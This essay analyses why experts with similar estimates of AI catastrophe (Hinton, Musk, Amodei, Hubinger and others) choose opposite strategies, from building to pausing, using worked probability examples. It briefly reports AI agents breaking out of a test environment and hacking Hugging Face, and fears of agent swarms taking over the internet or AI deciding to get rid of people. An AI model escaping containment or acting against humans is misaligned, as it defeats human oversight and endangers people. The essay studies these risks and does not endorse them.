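# Similar estimates of AI catastrophe, opposite strategies

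## Who says what about the risk, and what they do

Some of the people who know artificial intelligence best think it could cause a catastrophe, and many of them have estimated the probability. An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, or does damage on that scale, though people differ on what they include. People informally call a person's estimate of this probability their p(doom).

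People with a high p(doom) often want AI development stopped, and those with a low one are often content for it to continue. But between roughly 10 and 25 percent, p(doom) does not predict strategy. Some people in that range run or work for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Others with similar estimates want governments to forbid what those companies are trying to build.

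Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk are the simplest example of people with similar estimates and opposite strategies. Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems, sees a 10 to 20 percent risk of human extinction from AI within the next few decades, according to Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026). Musk has put the chance that AI destroys the world as high as 20 percent, according to Axios' column *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Hinton signed a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025, while Musk runs SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, one of the four biggest AI labs according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

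The two men also talk about the number differently. Hinton told the *Guardian* in October 2026 that if you heard a bus had a 10 percent chance of crashing, you would not get on. In July 2025, just after his company released Grok 4, Musk said that AI would most likely turn out well and that he had more or less accepted that it might not: "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." Axios reported the remark in *Amodei on AI* in September 2025.

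Hinton signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. The organisers describe superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories want its development prohibited until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in". The institute's newsletter names Hinton among the signatories, and Bloomberg reported his support on the day of release in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). According to the newsletter, AI researchers at the frontier labs OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. The statement has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures.

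This prohibition would apply only to superintelligence, so companies could still build and sell less capable AI. The organisers wrote in their press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, that such tools could help solve pressing problems. The prohibition would have no set end date, since nobody can say when a scientific consensus will form.

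A pause is a halt to the development of more capable AI models, either for a set time or until conditions are met. It is unilateral if one company or country halts while the others continue, and coordinated if all the leading developers or states halt together. Pacing is a milder measure in which developers deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

### The estimates

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave his best-known figure at an Axios event in September 2025. When asked for his p(doom), he said he hated the term, then put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent and the chance of their going really well at 75 percent. He had previously given a range of 10 to 25 percent.

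A year later, one of his own staff caused public alarm with a lower estimate. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which works on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. In September 2026, while supporting a colleague who had just resigned over the danger, Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* also reports that Hubinger said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board the same week. He expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if alignment does not improve first.

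Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, estimated at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction and called that figure "ridiculously high". He said this in a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research, which was gathering testimony from people inside the labs. The Jerusalem Post ran a Reuters story about the project under the title *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

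Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10 percent seemed a not unreasonable estimate of the risk, that 1 percent would be silly, and that nobody really knew how to work it out. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 carried the remarks in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). He was more confident that the danger would come sooner than he had thought. He once expected it in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now expects it in perhaps ten years or less.

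Numbers from people who campaign for a pause are harder to find, and the ones that exist tend to be higher. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, a campaign group that keeps a public list of p(doom) estimates. His entry is about 40 percent, with a note that the remaining 60 percent "consists largely of" the possibility that "we can pause". His estimate therefore already allows for the chance that his campaign succeeds. If "largely" means at least half of the 60 points, and a pause would prevent the catastrophe, then the scenarios without a pause make up at most 70 points, and catastrophe takes 40 of them. His chance of catastrophe if nobody pauses would be at least 57 percent.

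| Person | Stated estimate | Role | Position by late 2026 | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 25% (September 2025); earlier 10–25% | Chief executive, Anthropic | Build, more slowly; no pause | Axios; Axios |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% (reported 2025) | Head of SpaceX and its AI business, SpaceXAI | Build; endorsed slower development in September 2026 | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% (reported October 2026) | Nobel laureate and AI researcher | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Constantin |
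| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% within a decade (September 2026) | Head of Alignment Science, Anthropic | Works on safety inside a lab; warns in public | Axios |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% (September 2026) | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Works inside a lab; warns in public | The Jerusalem Post |
| Joep Meindertsma | About 40%, with a pause among the ways out (undated) | Founder, PauseAI | Pause now | PauseAI |

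These estimates are the probabilities that people give in public. Musk's and Amodei's figures predate the events that changed both men's positions in September 2026.

The table omits some of the labs' best-known opponents because their positions are easy to explain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is near the top of PauseAI's list. He ranks above a joke entry for ten trigger pulls of Russian roulette, which would kill the player about 84 percent of the time with one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin before each pull. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who believe that title will want to stop anyone from building it, and the gap between their estimates and Amodei's is enough to explain why they disagree with him.

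Other campaigners argue without giving a probability. Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, describes her work as a duty to protect sentient creatures in *Holly Elmore*, a short profile by the Future of Life Institute, and gives no probability there. In *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, an interview from December 2025, she dismissed one man's long post as "grade A cope". He saw a "significant" probability that companies like Anthropic would destroy the future of the species, but went on to justify a decision of his own. Her disagreement with the labs may not depend on probabilities at all, so her case is a poor test of why people who give equal probabilities choose different strategies.

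Hinton is the only person in the table who gives a figure between 10 and 25 percent and has also signed a call for prohibition. The lab researchers who signed with him may well hold similar estimates, but the organisers' summary doesn't include their estimates. People with similar estimates do favour opposite strategies, but the evidence for this includes few named people who want a stop.

### Four positions

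These people hold at least four positions on AI development, so "for" and "against" are too coarse to sort them. Someone with a p(doom) of 15 percent could consistently hold any of these positions.

One strategy is to build at full speed, with no limit except each company's own judgement. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia come closest to this position, and both oppose letting anyone else set the pace. As Huamani reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Zuckerberg thinks every lab has both the responsibility and the incentive to go at whatever pace safe training requires, and that legal liability keeps the incentive strong. Huang thinks market forces are already enough and no new laws are necessary. He has also said that a lab that lacks control of its AI should not ship it.

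A second position, called pacing, is to build more slowly. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, describes pacing similarly, saying that progress will stay rapid but be slower than it could be.

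Others would keep building for now but pause if certain conditions were met, such as a dangerous test result or an agreement by rivals to halt as well. OpenAI has moved some way towards this position. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would push for international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic itself would judge whether that was so, and the condition is so demanding that in practice his position is to build more slowly.

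The last position is to stop now and set conditions for restarting. PauseAI US wants an international treaty that halts frontier development until there is representative oversight and the work can continue safely. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. A photograph accompanying Huo's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) shows demonstrators marching through San Francisco on 11 July 2026 under the slogan "Stop the AI Race". The superintelligence statement also takes this position, but it would stop only one kind of AI.

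The last two positions both set conditions, but they differ in who has to produce the evidence. Under a conditional pause, development continues until somebody shows that it is too dangerous, whereas an immediate stop lasts until somebody shows that development is safe. When the evidence is poor, as Hinton thinks it is, this difference largely determines whether development continues.

### How the division moved in September 2026

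On Saturday 12 September 2026, the leaders of the biggest labs shifted position within nine hours. At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Amodei published his essay on pacing. An hour later, Musk quoted it on X and added, "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chairman of Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

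Amodei said two developments had changed his mind. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. He thought this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other was an incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. A reader who followed only his published percentages would have missed this change, because he gave reasons to think the danger is closer rather than a new p(doom).

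His plan has three steps. First, each lab gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI followed.

Not everyone in the industry backed the four. Zuckerberg and Huang objected to a coordinated slowdown for the reasons already given. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies in charge of it. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among those who argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know the announcement was an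 attempt to capture the regulators.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind and is now chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution, criticized the companies from the other direction. "Their version of pacing the frontier is 'don't speed up a lot,'" he told Reuters. He also thought the companies were exaggerating how much they needed one another's agreement. Their actions that month partly support him. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models in September, although OpenAI also said it had held back a more powerful one.

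Hinton continued to press governments. He addressed a briefing for senators on 16 September (Ma, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, 2026). On 13 October he joined Yoshua Bengio and about 400 other scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. That request is compatible with pacing, a pause or a ban.

Hinton and Musk disagree less than they did in 2025, since both now want AI development to go more slowly than it would if left alone. The disagreement over stopping remains. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", citing authoritarian rivals, the benefits of AI and his belief that safe AI is possible.

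### What might explain the difference

Two people who give similar estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe may favor different strategies for any of several reasons, and more than one may apply to the same pair.

- They may have different events in mind, so that one person's 20 percent is the death of everyone and the other's includes disasters that most people survive.
- They may differ in risk tolerance, the highest chance of catastrophe a person would accept for a given benefit.
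- The one who builds may believe in replaceability, which is the degree to which others would do the same work if one person or company stopped.
- The builder may be confident of having personal influence, and expect to bring the risk down by taking part.
- They may disagree about how much safety a pause would buy, that is, about how far the probability of catastrophe given a pause lies below the probability without one.
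- They may agree that a coordinated pause would help, and disagree about whether companies and governments could arrange one and trust each other to keep it.
- The stated estimate may differ from the person's credence, the degree of belief that shows in what someone would choose under uncertainty.

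## Whether two equal estimates are about the same event

Two people who both say 20 percent may be estimating the chance of different things. One may mean the death of every human by 2036, and the other may mean a disaster of some kind by the end of the century. If most of the apparent agreement between AI's builders and its opponents is of this kind, their opposite strategies need little further explanation, because the two groups never agreed about the risk.

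To compare two estimates, a reader needs to know four things about each:

- The outcome is the event the speaker is giving odds on. Human extinction is much narrower than "catastrophe", which may or may not include a world where people survive with no say in their future.
- The deadline is the date by which the event has to happen.
- The cause is how it comes about. An AI might escape human control, a terrorist might use one to design a virus, or a government might use one to dominate everybody else.
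- The assumptions about people cover what companies, governments and the speaker will do in the meantime.

People rarely supply all four when a journalist asks for their p(doom), and listeners fill the gaps with guesses of their own.

### What the speakers have in mind

Hubinger's estimate is the most exact of the well-known ones because it specifies both an outcome and a deadline. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he writes that AI "could kill all humans" and puts the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He considers the risk from existing models low, so he presumably has in mind a future system that nobody can control.

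Hubinger's post does not mention any assumptions about people. Maxwell's article adds one, saying that the danger exists "without proper safeguards". That condition would limit Hubinger's figure to worlds where people fail to put proper safeguards in place, but the figure in his post also covers worlds where the safeguards exist and don't work. "More than 10 percent" is also a minimum, so somebody who believed 60 percent could have written the same post.

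Amodei's 25 percent is much vaguer, and he set no deadline for it. Axios explained p(doom) to its readers as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei answered only with a chance of things going "really, really badly". He may have meant extinction alone, or also lesser harms that people would survive, such as mass unemployment. Since he surely counts extinction among the very bad outcomes, 25 percent is the most he could assign to it, and his actual figure may be far lower. His two numbers also add up to 100, which leaves no probability for a future that goes only fairly well, so he either thinks such a future impossible or has included it in one of the other two.

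Journalists have since made Amodei's estimate sound more precise than it was. He spoke of the future going badly, which Fortune (2026) interpreted as "our existence" going badly. When Hubinger's post caused alarm, Axios wrote that influential figures had echoed his position for years, and listed Amodei's 25 percent beside Hinton's and Musk's figures as evidence. Amodei's answer at the Axios event was too vague to show that he is more worried about extinction than Hinton is, but anyone who reads only the list will think so.

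Musk's estimate of catastrophe seems not to count humans losing control to AI. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that humans might no longer be in charge of the world in ten years, and put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026). In 赵's fuller account of the interview, *马斯克最新访谈*, Musk called it unlikely that humans would still be in control by then. He compared people to chimpanzees, who could hardly expect to run a world that contained something so much cleverer than they are. Yet he thought the most likely result was an age of material abundance by about 2036.

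Musk therefore thinks that humans will probably lose control and that this will probably turn out well. His 10 to 20 percent can't include every loss of control, or it would be above 50. If the loss of control he expects is permanent, someone who counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe in itself would get a much higher p(doom) from his views than he does. In September he told China Media Group that a good scenario was about 90 percent likely and a bad one 10 percent, according to Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026). Without a definition of "bad", it is hard to tell whether he had become more optimistic or was describing something else.

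Hinton has given almost the same range for years, but for different events. In December 2024 he told BBC radio 10 to 20 percent, which Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024) reported both as the chance of extinction within three decades and as the chance of "catastrophic consequences". In another interview, covered by Fortune, he gave it as the chance that "these things will take over", and said that he unfortunately agreed with Musk. A different Fortune article describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humans once somebody has developed superintelligence, which is a conditional probability. Constantin reported that by October 2026 Hinton was telling the *Guardian* he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk.

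Hinton's and Musk's ranges match if both men are estimating the odds of extinction. They differ if the outcome is AI taking over, which Hinton puts at 10 to 20 percent and Musk has put above 50 percent since July at the latest.

Hinton's answer to the BBC in September 2026 is easier to interpret, because the interviewer had a particular claim in front of her. According to 凤凰网, Victoria Derbyshire was surprised that Hinton broadly accepted the estimate of more than 10 percent for the death of all humans within ten years. (The article credits this to Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, but the number was Hubinger's.)

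The 10 percent risk that Hinton accepted for a single decade may well be a higher near-term estimate than his earlier 10 to 20 percent over thirty years. If the risk is spread evenly, 20 percent over thirty years comes to about 7 percent per decade, since 0.93 cubed is roughly 0.8, and 10 percent comes to about 3.5 percent. The even spread is only a rough guide, because the danger depends on when superintelligence arrives, but the change fits his statement that the time left has shrunk.

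Another of Hinton's estimates does not fit the pattern. *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), an El País interview published on 21 October 2026, quotes him in its headline as saying: "I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us". Six weeks earlier, he had told the BBC that 1 percent would be silly. He may have changed his mind or meant a narrower event. The headline gives no deadline or conditions, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

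### Why the cause matters

Two people can agree on the outcome and the deadline and still be worried about different events. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The "dominance doctrine" holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The "extinction doctrine" holds that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and end up dead or permanently disempowered. The "replacement doctrine" holds that AI will take over much human work without anything so drastic, though some who believe this fear extreme concentration of power or mass manipulation.

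The dominance and extinction camps largely agree about how fast AI will advance but disagree about whether its operators will be able to control it. Two people could both see a 20 percent chance of humanity being permanently disempowered, one mainly because an authoritarian state might win the race and rule permanently, and the other mainly because AI might escape from whoever builds it. The first would have a reason to keep democratic countries ahead, and the second would have a reason to slow everybody down.

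Amodei seems to have some of both worries. Amadori and colleagues quote him as writing that AI companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China", while in his essay on pacing he warns of AI agents taking over the internet. If his 25 percent includes both dangers, we would learn more about his strategy from how he divides it between them than from the total.

### Whether the number includes what people will do

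The risk of AI catastrophe depends on who builds AI, by what methods and how carefully, although the term p(doom) suggests that the risk is fixed. A person who says 20 percent might mean the chance of catastrophe if the world continues on its current path, the chance if somebody builds advanced AI by today's methods, or an overall probability that includes futures where people find a safer method or never build advanced AI.

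A person's estimate of the risk from AI built by today's methods can be quite different from their estimate of the overall risk. Suppose someone thinks that AI built by today's methods has a 30 percent chance of causing catastrophe, that people have a 60 percent chance of building it that way, and that the risk is 5 percent otherwise. The overall probability is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20 percent. This person could honestly answer "30 percent" or "20 percent", depending on which risk they took the question to be about.

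"The current path" is ambiguous too, since it may or may not include how people react to bad news. The heads of four labs endorsed slower development soon after the Hugging Face hack. Forecasters would already have lowered their estimates if they had expected such incidents to frighten people into acting, but not if they had simply extended existing trends.

Hinton appears to assume some reaction to the danger. He told the BBC that countries will end up cooperating because none of them wants AI to replace humans, and that his only doubt is whether they will do so in time. Musk told *The Economist* that he could not stop AI even if he wanted to, so futures in which people halt development contribute almost nothing to his overall estimate.

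Estimates are also hard to compare when they include the expected effects of the speaker's own work. If Amodei believes that Anthropic's safety work makes a catastrophe less likely, he would presumably put the risk above 25 percent in a world without Anthropic. Meindertsma's 40 percent likewise includes the possibility that PauseAI succeeds. The head of a lab and the head of a campaign against labs could both start at 40 percent and lower their estimates to 20 because each expects their own work to reduce the risk. Each might also think that the other's work increases it.

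### A worked example

Two hypothetical people, Ana and Ben, both say their p(doom) is 20 percent. Ana means any very bad outcome from AI by 2100, including disasters that humanity eventually recovers from. Ben means that AI kills everyone by the end of 2036. Each then divides the future up to 2100 into five possibilities, exactly one of which will happen.

| What happens by 2100 | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
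| AI kills everyone by the end of 2036 | 2% | 20% |
| AI kills everyone between 2037 and 2100 | 4% | 10% |
| People survive but permanently lose control | 6% | 15% |
| AI does enormous damage, and humanity recovers | 8% | 10% |
| None of these | 80% | 45% |

Ana and Ben both give 20 percent, but for different events. Ana's figure is the sum of her first four rows, while Ben's is his first row alone. Ana's first row is only 2 percent, a tenth of Ben's, and Ben's first four rows add up to 55 percent, nearly three times Ana's total.

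The gap between Ana's and Ben's estimates depends on which question they settle on, so there is no single correct measure of how much more worried Ben is. The numbers are made up but not unusual. Ana is like someone who says that things could go really badly, and Ben is like someone who says that AI could kill everyone within a decade.

### How wording changes the answers

Surveys provide some evidence of how much these differences matter. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers about extreme risks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to a survey in late 2023 that gave different groups differently worded questions.

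Respondents to one version estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Another version covered only cases where human inability to control advanced AI caused that outcome. The first version already included all of these cases, so the estimates should have been lower, but the median was 10 percent and the mean was 19.4 percent. A third version added a 100-year deadline to the original question, and the median was still 5 percent while the mean fell to 14.4 percent.

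Separate groups answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Because people tend to give round numbers, a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5 to 10. But the group's 2022 survey had produced the same two medians, so chance is a poor explanation. More likely, naming a specific cause made the danger easier to imagine.

Wording had a much larger effect on dates. The 2023 respondents gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about a similar milestone, every occupation becoming fully automatable, the date was 2116, nearly seventy years later.

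Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament estimated the chances of two outcomes with the same cause and deadline. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported that the median AI specialist gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 3 percent chance that it would cause human extinction by then. The median estimates from superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting shorter-term events, were about 2.1 percent and 0.4 percent. In both groups, the estimate for catastrophe was at least four times the estimate for extinction. If Amodei had a catastrophe of that size in mind and the specialists' ratio applied to his beliefs, his 25 percent would include about a 6 percent chance of extinction, or less if "really badly" also covers smaller disasters.

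All of this predates the events of 2026, and the newest evidence comes from individuals. Hinton's estimate stayed near 10 to 20 percent whether the event was extinction, a takeover or extinction after superintelligence, although these can't all be equally likely unless each leads almost inevitably to the next. His own explanation, given to CNN and reprinted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), is that people who offer such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling." A gut feeling may show how worried someone is without distinguishing between similar outcomes. Defining the events carefully can show that two estimates are about different things, but it can't make a rough guess precise.

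### Which matches survive

Among the people in the earlier table with estimates between 10 and 25 percent, only Hinton has signed a call for prohibition, so his estimate is the one to check against those of the four people at the labs.

We can't confirm that Hinton and Amodei are estimating the same event, because things could go "really, really badly", in Amodei's words, in ways that most people would survive. Hinton's and Musk's estimates are about the same event only if both mean extinction, and Musk has given no deadline. Nanda's estimate of at least 10 percent is for extinction, as Hinton's usually is, but it also lacks a date.

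Hubinger's estimate is the one most likely to be about the same event as Hinton's. Hinton was responding to it when he called 10 percent reasonable, so the outcome and the deadline are the same. Both men fear AI that acts against people without anyone telling it to. Ma quotes Hinton as saying that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", though Hinton also mentions cyberattacks and engineered viruses. Neither man has said exactly what he assumes about how companies and governments will behave. Hubinger also gave only a minimum, and his true figure may be well above it. If the 1 percent in El País is Hinton's considered view of the same event, the two estimates are not equal.

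Otherwise the two estimates match about as closely as public statements allow. Hinton wants governments to forbid the development of superintelligence until it is safe, while Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic, which is trying to build it, and wrote in the same post that the company was "trying its best". Their opposite strategies are unlikely to come from a difference in what they are predicting.

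## Why a single probability does not settle what to do

Hinton and Hubinger can agree about the risk and choose opposite strategies without either being mistaken. Two doctors can agree that a patient has a 20 percent chance of dying and still recommend different treatments, because they disagree about how surgery or drugs would change that chance. Choices about AI likewise depend on how much each option would change the risk, and people who agree about the total risk may disagree about all of those changes.

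### How the overall risk breaks down

Suppose for simplicity that the leading developers and states either agree on a coordinated pause before anyone builds superintelligence, or don't. The law of total probability, a basic rule for combining probabilities, then gives:

overall risk = (chance of a pause × risk with a pause) + (chance of no pause × risk without one)

The two risks on the right are conditional probabilities of catastrophe, one given that a pause happens and the other given that it doesn't. The overall risk is their average, weighted by how likely each case is. A person's p(doom) is only the left-hand side, and many different combinations of values on the right produce the same total.

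Campaigners for a pause try to raise the chance that one happens. Each point of probability they add moves from the second case to the first, so it lowers the overall risk in proportion to the gap between the two cases:

gain from campaigning = increase in the chance of a pause × (risk without a pause − risk with one)

Safety researchers at a lab mostly try to make AI less dangerous if development continues. In the simplest version, their work helps only if no pause happens:

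gain from lab work = chance of no pause × cut in the risk without a pause

The overall risk does not appear in either formula.

Public figures seldom estimate how much a given action would reduce the risk or how likely that action is. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down for even an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk" if developers used the time to advance alignment, but he put no figure on the reduction. Meindertsma, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent, lists a pause among the ways to avoid it but does not say how likely he thinks a pause is.

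### Ann and Ben

Ann and Ben are invented, like the earlier pair who meant different events by 20 percent, but Ann and Ben mean the same event. They also have the same values. Both want to do whatever lowers the risk most, and they would accept the same amount of risk in return for AI's benefits.

Ann gives a pause a 5 percent chance and thinks it would roughly halve the risk of catastrophe, from 20.5 percent to 10.5 percent. Her overall estimate is 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 20.5 = 0.525 + 19.475 = 20 percent.

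Ben thinks a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 25 percent to 5 percent. He gives a pause a 25 percent chance of happening, so his overall estimate of the risk is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 25 = 20 percent.

They also disagree about what they could achieve. Ann thinks her campaigning could raise the chance of a pause by 1 percentage point, and her safety work at a lab could cut the no-pause risk by 1 point. Ben thinks his campaigning would raise the chance of a pause by 5 points, and his lab work would cut the no-pause risk by only 0.2.

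| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | 20% | 20% |
| Gain from campaigning | 0.01 × (20.5 − 10.5) = 0.1 points | 0.05 × (25 − 5) = 1.0 points |
| Gain from lab work | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 points | 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 points |
| Choice | Joins a lab | Campaigns for a pause |

Ann expects to do more than nine times as much good at a lab as outside one, while Ben expects to do more than six times as much good outside a lab as at one. If each achieves what they expect, Ann will put the overall risk at 19.05 percent and Ben will put it at 19 percent, so they will still nearly agree about the total.

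No ordinary person could change the world's chances by a whole percentage point. But dividing all four effects by a million shrinks the gains by the same factor and leaves each person's choices unchanged.

A different total might not change the choice either. If Ann added 10 percentage points to both of her conditional risks, her p(doom) would rise to 30 percent. But the gap between the two cases would still be 10 points and a pause would be no more likely, so she would still join the lab.

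To judge an action with the formula, Ben needs the risk he would expect if his own campaigning brought the pause about. His 5 percent is the risk in futures where a pause happens, and those may be futures where governments already trust each other, which would be safer than average even without a pause. Some of his 20-point gap would then come from the trust, and a pause that his campaign forced on suspicious governments would achieve less. The error can also go the other way. If governments pause only after a disaster has shown how dangerous AI is, the futures with a pause are more dangerous than average to begin with, and the gap understates how much the pause helps.

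Yudkowsky objects to p(doom) on similar grounds, although he is one of the people most associated with it. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he writes that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the probability of catastrophe given a particular action, and that people with the same numbers may have wildly different models. He would rather ask people for the smallest policy they think would prevent extinction. One commenter complained that this treats prevention as all or nothing, when any policy leaves some risk. Another found it most useful to estimate the risk given both how hard AI turns out to be to align and what precautions people take, which is the same formula with more cases.

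### The world, a company and a person

Arguments about p(doom) often switch between three different questions: whether the world should pause, whether one company should stop if the others don't, and whether one person should work for that company. If Ann could decide for the whole world, she would pause tomorrow, because that would cut the risk from 20.5 percent to 10.5 percent. In reality she can only raise the chance of a pause from 5 percent to 6 percent. So she can favour a global pause, vote for one and work at a lab without contradicting herself.

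Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, has publicly taken much the same position. He left the funder Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company, including Anthropic, try to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. But he does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down unilaterally, much less that people who worry about safety should refuse to work there.

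Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey of researchers, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that the harm from stopping AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from stopping it too little. She also thinks society would probably start again after a halt. She likens refusing to stop for fear of never restarting to being on fire and refusing water for fear of never getting warm again. Her argument compares two options instead of starting from an overall probability of catastrophe. It concerns what society should do, so someone could accept all of it and still be unsure whether one company should stop while its rivals continue.

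Amodei now separates these two questions as well. In *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, Betz (2026) reported on 7 December that Amodei would support a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China, and that Amodei warned against the United States delaying alone. Either he has softened since he rejected a pause in November, or he was mainly objecting then to pauses that others wouldn't join.

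Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) distinguishes what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, it recommends that every developer make a strong case that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Making that case would probably require security good enough to stop well-resourced thieves. Regardless of its rivals, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on how to detect such threats. It promises to follow some of the stricter recommendations only when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

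Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever anyone else did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, some of the old policy's unilateral commitments are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead without them, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research. The company admits this has not happened yet. Its reasoning has shifted from the size of a risk to how much difference its own restraint would make.

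Carlsmith considers whether labs that think alike, and so may choose alike, should each follow the policy they want all of them to follow, as two prisoners would do well to stay silent together. He rejects this argument for the present race because some developers seem determined to press ahead whatever the others do. He does think that Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

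An individual's choice can differ from the company's too. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but says this wouldn't settle whether he should work there. New employees usually strengthen whatever their employer is already doing, so anyone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm by default. A particular job can still be an exception. He thinks it is right for certain people to work on safety at Anthropic, and names two, including Hubinger.

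Many people at the labs want outsiders to be able to slow them down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, added that nobody is willing to stop unilaterally and that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". The signatories requested the means to slow down rather than a pause, so we can't infer how many of them would vote for a pause. But Gao's work at OpenAI is no evidence that he would vote against one.

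### When the overall number matters

We can infer a good deal about strategy from a p(doom) near zero or near certainty, because p(doom) is an average, and an average can be extreme only if most of what goes into it is extreme. If someone gives a pause a 5 percent chance, as Ann does, their overall estimate limits what they can consistently believe about the risk with a pause and the risk without one, because neither can be below 0 or above 100 percent.

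| Overall risk | Possible risk with a pause | Possible risk without one | Possible effect of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0–2% | 0–0.1% | From 0.1 points lower to 2 points higher |
| 20% | 0–100% | 15.8–21.1% | From 21 points lower to 84 points higher |
| 99% | 80–100% | 98.9–100% | From 20 points lower to 1 point higher |

The bottom row shows how the limits arise. Even if catastrophe were certain without a pause, futures without one would account for only 95 of the 99 percentage points. The other 4 must come from the 5 percent of futures with a pause, so the risk in those futures is at least 80 percent.

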